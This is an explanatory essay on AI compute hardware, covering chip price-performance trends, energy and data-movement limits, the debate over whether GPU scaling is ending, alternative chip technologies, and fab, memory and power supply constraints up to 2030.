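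Links between chips help them run closer to their peak speed but don't raise that peak. GPUs that share a large model exchange results many times during each calculation and often wait for one another. Nvidia's H100 servers connected eight GPUs at 900 gigabytes per second each. A Blackwell rack connects 72 at twice that speed, and some of its switches add up results passing through them, which halves the traffic. More chips could be linked, but Dally notes that electrical cables have to be short to carry signals this fast, which is why Nvidia packs its racks so tightly. Measures of peak speed per dollar exclude the benefit of these links, and usually the cost of the rack too.

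### What a dollar buys

Forecasts depend more on speed per dollar than on speed per chip. For a 2026 study, Epoch AI combined estimates of prices and quarterly sales for 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. The series covers 2023 through 2025 in constant 2025 dollars and weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it that quarter.

An exponential fit gives growth of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years.

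Actual growth in performance per dollar was uneven. It was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to H100s. It then rose to close to 100% a year as Blackwell's share of spending increased from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to almost 80% by the end of 2025. Chips bought in 2025 averaged 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

Pricing explains much of the jump. Epoch AI's figures imply that the GB200, a widely sold version of Blackwell, cost about 1.4 times as much as an H100 in 2025 but had two dies instead of one, so Nvidia was charging nearly 30% less per die. The lower price per die improved value about 1.4-fold, and faster dies improved it another 1.25-fold. Nvidia's margins leave room for more such price cuts, but not indefinitely.

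### Which operations to count

The study measures speed in bit-operations per second, which is the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100 reaches about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ at both 16 and 8 bits, because it does twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. A shorter format raises this measure only if operations per second increase by a larger factor than the length falls. The GB300, which uses Blackwell Ultra, does about six times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 16 bits, although the numbers are a quarter as long.

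For example, Epoch AI compares the GB300 with Nvidia's P100 of 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so it offers about 37 times the performance per dollar. The table shows how much this ratio depends on the unit of performance. Epoch AI calculated the row for bit-operations, and the other rows are estimates based on its data on speeds, prices and spending.

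| What is counted | GB300 speed relative to P100 | GB300 value relative to P100 | Trend in chips sold, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit operations | 8× | 1.5× | Roughly flat (Nvidia only) |
| 16-bit operations | 125× | 23× | About 40% a year |
| Bit-operations | 200× | 37× | 49% a year |
| Operations in each chip's shortest format | 800× | 145× | About 90% a year |

(The estimated trends at 16 bits and in the shortest format assume that only Blackwell chips benefited from 4-bit arithmetic, and that the other chips ran twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.)

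The 32-bit figures understate the progress of AI chips because designers have deliberately neglected 32-bit arithmetic. The figures for the shortest format overstate it, since a 4-bit operation is less useful than a 16-bit one. Bit-operations are a reasonable compromise, but the 40% trend is more relevant to a developer who trains at 16 bits. For that developer, the GB300 is worse value than the GB200 because it costs more and is no faster at 16 bits.

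Starting the comparison with the P100 also makes the improvement look larger. The P100 was Nvidia's last flagship before tensor cores, and its successor, the V100, was about six times faster at 16-bit arithmetic. A comparison starting with the V100 would leave out that jump.

Estimates of annual growth in speed per chip, ignoring price, also vary. Epoch AI gives 36% at 16 bits and a similar rate at 32 bits. The introduction to its hardware database gave around 20% for raw operations, excluding gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats.

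### Earlier estimates

An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs in the data that machine-learning researchers commonly used, though with a wider interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years, and 2.95 years for the GPUs that offered the best value in each month.

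The study suggested that GPUs used in machine learning seemed to improve faster partly because laboratories had started to choose better ones. The same caution applies to the 2026 study, since its average rises whenever buyers switch to better-value chips, even if those chips were already on sale.

Older estimates varied more widely. The same study cites a doubling time of 1.5 years from the Median Group in 2018. It also cites a 2019 analysis by Asya Bergal, which found 4.4 years at 32 bits but 1.8 years for combined multiply-and-add operations at 16 bits. The 1.8-year figure came from only nine data points. In a 2020 forecast of AI timelines, the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed 2.5 years, very close to what Epoch AI later found. Jensen Huang of Nvidia claimed a 25-fold improvement every five years, or a doubling every 13 months. He was describing speed, not value, and the study found that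 his figure greatly overstated the overall trend.

The fall from about 2.5 years to 1.7 is weak evidence that progress has accelerated, because the unit changed. The earlier study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, used 32-bit speed. One of its authors later commented on the Alignment Forum that this was the wrong measure because it ignores tensor cores and shorter number formats. By then, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* had estimated that 16-bit tensor cores alone gave roughly a tenfold speed-up. Our World in Data's series still uses 32-bit speeds, so it misses the same gains.

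### How far to trust the 49%

All of these series use peak speed, which a new chip may take months to approach. Nvidia had only about a week to prepare the H100 for its first round of MLPerf, an independent set of AI benchmarks. Dally says better software made the same chips 2.5 to 3 times faster six months later. Counting a chip's full peak speed from the day it goes on sale therefore dates some of the improvement too early. Using peak speed also hides differences between chips in memory speed and software.

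Prices are a bigger problem when comparing companies. Epoch AI uses what the main owner of each chip pays. For Nvidia's chips this is a market price that includes Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so the study uses roughly what they pay to have them made. On this basis Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 delivers 4.4 times as much. An outside customer would pay more for either chip, and the gap is little evidence of better engineering.

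A change in the mix of chips can also move the average, even if no chip has improved. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, offers about a third of the H100's value. It made up about a tenth of spending in early 2025 and had disappeared from the data by the end of the year, which raised the average. More spending on Google's chips would have the same effect. The study also uses one fixed price for most chips, so it misses later discounts.

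The series covers only twelve quarters and includes only one large change of generation. Performance stayed flat and then jumped, so an exponential curve doesn't fit it very well, and the result depends on the dates chosen. Between the first quarter and the last, performance rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, or about 40% a year rather than 49%. In the last quarter of 2025 it rose by only about 2%, because most buyers had already switched to Blackwell. The confidence interval reflects only how far these quarters scatter around the curve, so it leaves out the uncertainty about whether the next generation will bring a similar jump.

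Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is fast enough to continue the trend if its price doesn't rise too much. SemiAnalysis puts its speed at 50 petaFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers, about 3.3 times that of Blackwell Ultra (GB300). If Rubin appears a year after the GB300, it could cost up to 2.2 times as much and still match 49% annual growth in performance per dollar. The comparison uses 4-bit speeds, so it is less informative about training at higher precision.

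### The price of compute in 2030

The table shows what it would cost, five years later, to buy the computing speed that $1 billion of chips provided in late 2025, at the study's low, central and high rates. Prices are in 2025 dollars and exclude electricity and buildings.

| Growth in performance per dollar | Improvement by late 2030 | Price of the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| 36% a year | 4.7× | $215 million |
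| 49% a year | 7.3× | $136 million |
| 66% a year | 12.6× | $79 million |

The 2.46-year doubling time from the older study would give a price of about $245 million, slightly above the low-growth case. At the 6% growth seen before Blackwell, the price would still be about $750 million.

The low rate looks like the safest of the three. Nvidia has already made the gain from tensor cores, number lengths can be halved only a few more times, and TSMC's roadmap includes only modest improvements in transistors. The central rate is still possible if competition from Google and others forces Nvidia to accept lower margins, or if designers find new savings, as they repeatedly have. The high rate would require repeated jumps close to the size of Blackwell's.

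Even the high rate would add only 1.1 orders of magnitude in five years, and the low rate would add 0.67. The training compute of frontier language models has recently grown by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. At that pace, five years of better value would supply only about 11 to 19 months of growth, and developers would have to get most of the rest by spending more.

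## Energy, heat and data movement as limits on chips

Physical limits allow chips far more efficient than today's. One published estimate puts the maximum efficiency of the present kind of chip at about 200 times that of the H100, which would take roughly two decades to reach at the recent rate of progress. Supplying the arithmetic units with data is a more immediate problem, because memory and the links between chips have improved much more slowly than the arithmetic units.

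### The minimum energy of a computation

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

**Minimum energy per erased bit = *kT* ln 2**

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasure reduces the bit's possible states from two to one, which lowers its disorder. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much disorder, which they do by warming up.

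An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP. This is about 240 million times Landauer's minimum, but chips cannot improve by nearly that much, because one FLOP involves much more than erasing one bit. Even a bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, about 30 of which switch in each operation. Random thermal motion would also often flip a signal that had only the minimum energy, and a reliable signal needs ten to a hundred times more energy. The chip also uses energy to charge the wires between its transistors.

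Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, tried to estimate a realistic limit. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all current processors. Their model adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

**Energy per FLOP = switches × energy per switch + wires × length × capacitance per length × voltage²**

They gave each quantity a range of values that the best possible CMOS chip might reach.

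| Quantity | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Transistors switched, and wires charged, per 4-bit FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Average length of wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Capacitance of wire | 0.2 pF/cm | 2 pF/cm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The range is widest for the number of switches, which depends on how much circuitry a chip needs besides the multipliers. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, which is around ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier would need. Voltage also matters a lot because energy rises with its square. In theory a transistor can work at 36 millivolts, but it would carry only about four times more current when on than when off, and correcting the resulting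 errors would probably use up the energy saved. The model omits leakage because it is small in modern transistors.

Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations from these ranges, and the typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieves. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction, which gives a remaining gain of roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold. An H100 operation uses 8.4 orders of magnitude more energy than Landauer's minimum, and this kind of chip can probably close only about 2.3 orders of magnitude of that gap.

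The inputs are mostly informed guesses, so the distribution is no more reliable than they are. The result also depends on the conversion between number formats. Nvidia's B200 performs about 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule without sparsity, which is 470 times below the limit, but at 16 bits it is only about 120 times below. The two figures differ because real chips save less energy by using shorter numbers than the square rule predicts.

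According to the same study, the energy efficiency of GPUs has doubled about every 2.7 years. A 207-fold gain is 7.7 doublings, so at that pace chips would reach the limit in the early 2040s. If the limit is a 40-fold gain, they would reach it in about 2037. Both dates are too late for the limit to determine whether AGI arrives by 2030, but it matters for forecasts that run to the middle of the century.

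Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and running it for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $3,000. But even if chips were free, energy efficiency would limit how cheap computing could become. The electricity for a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost about $20 billion on H100s running at peak speed, and about $100 million on chips at the estimated efficiency limit.

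### Why moving a number costs more than multiplying it

The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to its length. Wires on a chip have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, a figure that hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. At 0.7 volts, sending one bit along a centimetre of wire therefore takes about 1 picojoule. The wires inside an arithmetic circuit are a few hundred nanometres long, so charging one takes tens of thousands of times less energy.

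Ho and colleagues put a 16-bit operation at about 0.15 picojoules and reading one bit from DRAM, a computer's main memory, at about 5 picojoules. Reading a 16-bit number then takes 80 picojoules, more than 500 times the energy of multiplying it. AI chips reduce this energy with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips that sit next to the processor and connect to it through thousands of short wires. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), a paper from Google, lists a recent HBM stack at 1,638 gigabytes per second and 40 watts. That is about 3 picojoules per bit, roughly a tenth of the figure for an ordinary memory module, but fetching a 16-bit number still takes over 300 times as much energy as multiplying it.

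Memory is slow as well as energy-intensive. In 1995 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee predicted that processors would spend more and more of their time waiting for data, a problem they called the "memory wall". *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware used for AI rose about 60,000-fold, while memory bandwidth (the rate at which data can be read) rose 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips rose 30-fold.

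The gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth has continued to grow, though more slowly. From Nvidia's A100 to its B200, peak 16-bit speed rose about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has also become more expensive. Ma and Patterson found that the price of a single HBM stack per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth rose 1.35-fold from 2023 to 2025, because taller stacks are harder to make. Over roughly the same period, the price of ordinary DRAM fell by about half.

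### The roofline model

A chip can tolerate slow memory if it uses each number many times after fetching it. Arithmetic intensity measures this as the number of FLOP performed per byte read from memory. The roofline model, named after the shape of its graph, uses it to work out how fast a job can run:

**Attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)**

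An H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, so it can do about 600 FLOP in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory. A job that does fewer FLOP per byte than this is limited by memory bandwidth, and faster arithmetic units would not speed it up.

Suppose eight H100s run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with 8-bit parameters, which take up 405 gigabytes. To produce one token, the chips must read every parameter once and do 2 FLOP with each. The intensity is therefore 2 FLOP per byte, one three-hundredth of what the chips need to reach peak speed. Together the chips can read 26.8 terabytes per second, so one pass through the model takes 15 milliseconds. The operator can raise the intensity by serving many conversations at once, because the chips can then read each parameter once and use it for all of them.

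| Conversations at once | FLOP per byte | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 66 | 66 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 64 | 66 | 2,100 | 11% |
| 300 | 600 | 66 | 20,000 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 100% |

Up to about 300 conversations, extra users are almost free. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the limit and everyone's text appears more slowly.

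Real systems do worse than this, partly because the eight chips also have to exchange results. A language model also stores intermediate results for all the text so far in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Every conversation has its own cache, so one read can't serve several conversations. The cache grows with the length of the text, which makes the long answers of reasoning models especially demanding. Ma and Patterson conclude that generating text needs more memory bandwidth, more memory capacity and faster links, but hardly needs more arithmetic.

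Gholami and colleagues showed the effect by comparing two older language models on an Intel processor. BERT-Base and GPT-2 are nearly the same size and need about the same number of operations, but BERT-Base processes a whole text at once, while GPT-2 generates text one token at a time. GPT-2 took far longer at every text length they tested. A FLOP count alone is therefore a poor guide to how long a model takes to run.

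Training needs much less memory traffic per calculation than generating text does, because the whole text is available from the start and the chips can process millions of tokens together. When an H100 multiplies two square matrices of 8-bit numbers, arithmetic and memory transfers take equal time if each side is about 900 numbers long. The matrices in large models are many times bigger, so arithmetic takes longer than memory transfers. Data movement becomes a problem when developers divide those matrices among more and more chips.

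### How links between chips limit a training run

Each training step processes a batch of text, and the next step can't start until the network has updated its parameters. Developers who want to train a larger model in the same amount of time need more chips to share the work of each step. They can give groups of chips different parts of the batch, different layers of the network or different pieces of each matrix. In "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, they can also put different groups of parameters on different chips.

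All these methods give each chip a smaller piece of work. If a chip multiplies two square matrices of side *d*, the arithmetic grows with *d*³, but the data it has to exchange grows only with *d*². Halving *d* cuts the arithmetic eightfold and the data fourfold, so each operation needs twice as much communication. With enough chips, communication takes longer than arithmetic, and the chips sit idle until data arrives.

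Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a training run can get before data movement limits it. Their simulator searches for the fastest way to divide a three-month run among a given number of chips. They counted a run as limited by data movement once utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For H100s connected in the usual way, this happens at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That was about 100 times the largest run at the time, and they expected developers to reach it in about three years.

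Larger runs are still possible beyond that point, but they waste more of the hardware. The absolute limit in the analysis comes from delays that no number of extra chips can shorten. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that each matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication. The calculation then goes as follows:

- A network with 100 layers needs at least 400 multiplications in sequence for one step, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
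- Three months have room for about 2.2 billion steps of that length.
- With 4 million tokens per batch, the network can process at most 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
- A common rule for efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a network of 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
- At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run totals about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The result depends on the square of the batch size, the delay and the length of the run, so small errors in these quantities lead to larger errors in the result. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give it an uncertainty of one or two orders of magnitude. They also tested which changes would move the point at which utilisation starts to fall.

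| Assumption | Conventional model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| H100s connected in the usual way | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All chips linked at the speed Nvidia uses within a server | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP | 1 × 10³² FLOP |

Better chips do not necessarily raise the threshold. For conventional models, it is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the H100, compared with 3 × 10²⁸ with the older A100. The H100 does arithmetic about three times faster, but its network is only twice as fast, so data movement becomes the bottleneck sooner. Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks have faster links and should allow larger training runs.

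Batch size could matter more than any improvement in hardware. A larger batch gives every chip more to do between updates. But beyond a "critical batch size", extra text hardly improves the update, because the batch already gives a good estimate of the direction in which to change the network's parameters. This critical size grows as models improve, and nobody knows exactly how fast. The baseline assumption is that it rises with the sixth root of training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported growth closer to the cube root, and that assumption raises the threshold for H100s from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

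The batch size is so uncertain that the threshold is better read as a warning about engineering difficulty than as a ceiling. Developers may also run out of money before they reach it. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP on H100s would have cost over a trillion dollars. The analysis covers only training on existing text, but developers now use a growing share of compute to have models generate and learn from their own attempts. Separate groups of chips can produce those attempts with much less communication.

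### Whether GPUs are nearly exhausted

Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, drew a far stronger conclusion from the cost of moving data. Dettmers works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, and did some of the research that made 4-bit numbers practical for language models. His argument has several steps:

- Computation consists of bringing distant information together and then transforming it. Smaller transistors make the transformation much cheaper but help less with the movement, so memory takes up ever more of the chip. A manufacturer could easily put ten times more arithmetic on a chip, but the memory could not keep it busy.
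- GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Everything since has come from features that designers can add only once, such as tensor cores, HBM and 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and these are now used up. Better ways of connecting chips in a rack will run out in 2026 or 2027.
- Steady improvement in AI requires exponentially growing resources. Improving GPUs used to supply that growth at roughly constant cost. Without them the cost itself grows exponentially, which leaves one or two more years of scaling.
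- AGI would have to do physical work as well, and data for training robots is too expensive to collect.

Dan Fu, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, replied a week later. He is also a vice-president of Together AI, which sells AI computing and so has an interest in the answer. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that developers waste most of the computing capacity they already have. Training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 reached only about 20% of peak speed, and inference often stays below 10%. Fu also argued that released models are a lagging indicator because developers trained them on older chips, and that clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had yet to show their effect. He expected further gains from training with 4-bit numbers.

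Dettmers's claim about 2018 is wrong as stated. Nvidia had already introduced tensor cores in 2017, and performance per dollar across all AI chips sold rose by about 50% a year from 2023 to 2025. Even memory bandwidth, the measure most favourable to his argument, quadrupled between the A100 of 2020 and the B200 of 2024. His argument about the kind of improvement is stronger, because much of the gain came from using fewer bits per number and adding matrix units, and neither can deliver as much again.

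Nvidia's 2026 generation, Rubin, is a good test of Dettmers's prediction that no significant improvements remain. SemiAnalysis puts Rubin at about 3.3 times the speed of Blackwell Ultra, with both using 4-bit numbers, so the gain does not come from a shorter number format. That counts against his prediction, but memory bandwidth has grown less. In Ma and Patterson's table, each HBM4 stack for Rubin delivers 2,048 gigabytes per second, against 1,254 for the previous type, and both generations have eight stacks per GPU. At those speeds, bandwidth per GPU rises only 1.6-fold, so a job limited by memory bandwidth will gain about half as much as the 3.3-fold figure suggests. This is the imbalance Dettmers describes, although bandwidth is still improving.

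Fu's 20% utilisation figure leaves room for improvement, but developers can make that gain only once. Raising utilisation from 20% to 50% would give 2.5 times as much compute from the same chips, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. Frontier training compute has recently grown that much in about seven months. Low utilisation also results partly from the problem Dettmers describes. Meta trained Llama 3.1 at around 40% utilisation, and mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 are harder to run efficiently because they do less arithmetic relative to the memory and communication they need. For inference, the roofline model predicts single-digit percentage utilisation whenever an operator serves only a few conversations at once, and better software cannot remove that limit without changing how the language model generates text.

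Recent evidence on 4-bit training supports Fu. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, report that Nvidia's 4-bit format now supports training as well as inference at close to 16-bit accuracy. They work at Nvidia, so independent confirmation on a frontier model would be more convincing. If the claim holds, developers who now train at 8 bits could roughly double their speed and halve the data they move for each number. Combined with a rise to 50% utilisation, the faster training would give a fivefold gain, somewhat short of the order of magnitude that Together AI suggests. Moving to 4 bits would also use up one more of the steps on Dettmers's list.

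Dettmers partly inferred a plateau from models released in late 2025. The point about lagging models is a good reason not to do this, but it concerns timing, so it has no bearing on how far chips can eventually improve.

Even if GPUs stopped improving, Dettmers's conclusion about AGI would not follow. He never estimates how much compute AGI would take, so he cannot show that the remaining growth in compute falls short. Developers could also keep buying more chips for as long as they could pay for them. The last step of his argument applies only if AGI has to do physical work.

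Dettmers and Fu disagree less about practice than the titles of their pieces suggest. In a joint interview, The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both said AI agents had become valuable for their own work. Fu cited the low-level GPU programs his team specialises in. The episode also covered alternatives already in use to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Dettmers's essay had called the transformer close to physically optimal.

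### Alternatives to current chips

Several technologies, at very different stages of development, could relax these limits. Some chips that avoid the memory wall are already on sale. Companies such as Groq and Cerebras fill their chips with SRAM, a fast memory that sits beside the arithmetic circuits, and these chips generate text very quickly. Groq's chip reads its memory at about 80 terabytes per second, 24 times the H100's rate, but holds only hundreds of megabytes. At 500 megabytes per chip, Llama 3.1 405B would need about 800 chips. Cerebras makes a single chip from an entire wafer and fits tens of gigabytes on it, which is still too little for the largest models. Ma and Patterson note that both companies later had to add external DRAM.

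**Stacking in three dimensions.** Manufacturers already stack memory chips up to 16 high in HBM. The next step is to add arithmetic circuits to the stack, so that data travels only a fraction of a millimetre. The research roadmap *AI+HW 2035* (2026) regards this integration as essential. Ma and Patterson describe a version with processors in the bottom layer of an HBM stack, which keeps the same bandwidth but uses a half to a third of the power. Designs with denser connections could also raise the bandwidth.

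Heat is the main obstacle to stacking chips. A stack has less surface than the same chips laid side by side, and the layers in the middle can lose heat only through their neighbours. Designers can reduce the heat by running the processors slowly and at low voltage. This is acceptable for generating text, which needs little arithmetic, but it would slow training, where arithmetic is the bottleneck. Stacking therefore looks likely to make AI cheaper to run before it makes larger training runs possible.

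Samsung, SK Hynix and UPMEM have built processors into memory chips. This design provides five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt, but the software must split the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. Ma and Patterson think splitting large language models this way is too difficult in data centres, and consider the design more promising for phones.

**Optical links.** Light loses little energy as it travels through a fibre, while an electrical signal needs more energy for every extra centimetre of wire. Data centres use optical connections between racks, and Google connects thousands of TPUs through optical switches. The remaining steps are to extend optical links to the processor and to replace the short copper cables inside racks. If these steps gave every chip in a cluster the bandwidth now available within a server, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's threshold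 would rise about 20-fold, to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Optical links would do much less to reduce delay. Light takes only about half a microsecond to cross 100 metres of fibre, so distance accounts for little of the 9 microseconds in the analysis. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication inside a single A100. Reducing that minimum requires changes to the chip and its software.

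**Analogue computing.** An analogue chip can store each parameter as the conductance of a tiny component. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up, so the circuit multiplies and adds without fetching the parameters. In principle this removes the largest use of energy. But electrical noise limits the accuracy, and the chip has to convert its results to digital form and back between layers, which takes energy. Training is even harder because it changes every parameter at every step. Analogue circuits are best suited to work that needs little accuracy, but 4-bit digital arithmetic can now do such work using little energy. No developer is known to have trained a frontier model on analogue chips.

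**Reversible computing.** Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards, and it can recover most of the energy in its wires instead of turning it into heat. To do so it has to move charge slowly. If *R* is the resistance of the circuit, *C* its capacitance and *t* the time it takes to switch, the loss is roughly

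**Energy lost = (*RC* ÷ *t*) × *CV*²**

Switching a reversible circuit ten times more slowly cuts its energy loss tenfold, but the owner then needs ten times as many chips to do the same work. At the 2023 prices that Ho and colleagues cite, five years of electricity cost only a tenth as much as the chip, so the extra chips would cost far more than the electricity they saved. Reversible circuits would become attractive if chips grew very cheap relative to power, or if a data centre could not obtain more electricity at any price. They also require redesigned circuits and timing, so Ho and colleagues leave them out of their estimate. Reversible circuits and analogue chips might eventually exceed the 200-fold limit, but neither is developed enough to include in a forecast for the next ten years.

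## Chip factories, memory, power and money

The world's total computing power depends on how many AI chips companies can make, house and supply with electricity, and on how good each chip is. According to Epoch AI's figures for November 2026, the computing power sold has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Better performance per dollar explains only part of the recent growth, so spending on chips must have grown about 1.7-fold a year, which accounts for 0.23 of the 0.40 orders of magnitude gained each year.

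Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in large numbers.

### From wafer to data centre

A silicon wafer spends months in a fab (a chip factory) while machines build circuits on it layer by layer. For most AI chips, TSMC then mounts the finished dies next to stacks of fast memory (HBM) on a base with very fine wiring, in a packaging process called CoWoS. Server makers assemble the packages into racks, and a data centre operator connects the racks to power, cooling and each other.

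Some of the chips sold are therefore not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same computing power. About 16 million were in use by then if installation took three months, but only 12 million if it took six.

Adding capacity takes much longer than installing chips. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for each step, except that the entry for the gigawatt site is from Epoch AI's November 2026 figures.

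| What a company needs | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of existing chips | 6 months |
| A data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1–2 years |
| A gigawatt data centre | 2.1 years |
| A large power plant | 2–3 years |
| New equipment in an existing fab | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Nobody has built a leading-edge fab nearly that fast, so most of the chips sold before 2030 will have to come from fabs that already exist or are under construction.

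### Wafers

Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X all use TSMC's N3 process, the generation before N2. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reports estimates from SemiAnalysis that AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. SemiAnalysis expected N3 to run at more than 100% of its nominal capacity in late 2026, because TSMC was moving some production steps to other fabs.

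AI chip output has been able to grow quickly, even though total chip factory capacity grows slowly, because AI companies have taken a larger share of the wafers. TSMC told investors in October 2026 that its total capacity had historically grown by 5–9% a year (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, in Korean). Raising AI's share of N3 wafers from 60% to 86% gives AI companies 43% more wafers even if TSMC adds no capacity, but going from 86% to 100% would add only another 16%. The wafers come mostly from smartphones, whose sales have weakened as memory prices rose. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the N3 wafers now used for phones could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs.

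After that, growth has to come from new fabs and newer processes. TSMC expects its N2 family's capacity to more than double in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). Its second Arizona fab should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule, and an additional N3 fab in Tainan should follow in the first half of 2028. In *台积电法说会*, 张 (2026) reported from the same earnings call that TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way.

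TSMC kept its 2026 budget for fabs and equipment at $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The company said demand for CoWoS packaging was strong and promised enough capacity, but gave no numbers. In 2024, packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks in making AI chips. SemiAnalysis now considers wafer supply an equally important bottleneck and doesn't expect TSMC to meet demand for at least two years.

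TSMC says that demand exceeds supply, even after accounting for its customers' finances and access to electricity, and that supply will be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. It sent teams to the United States to check on power and construction. TSMC had reason to reassure investors, since Asian chip shares were falling on the day it said this. But it is spending its own money on fabs that would stand partly empty if it were wrong, and it has usually been too cautious about AI. Its capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began.

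### Memory

HBM needs roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and SemiAnalysis expects the ratio to approach four with Rubin's HBM4. Moving wafers to HBM therefore removes far more ordinary memory from the market than it adds to AI chips.

South Korea's SK hynix, one of three main HBM suppliers, says its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that this includes volumes still under negotiation. Signed long-term contracts cover a little over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK hynix (2026) expects the shortage to last through 2030 because leading-edge memory is hard to make and new plants are slow to build.

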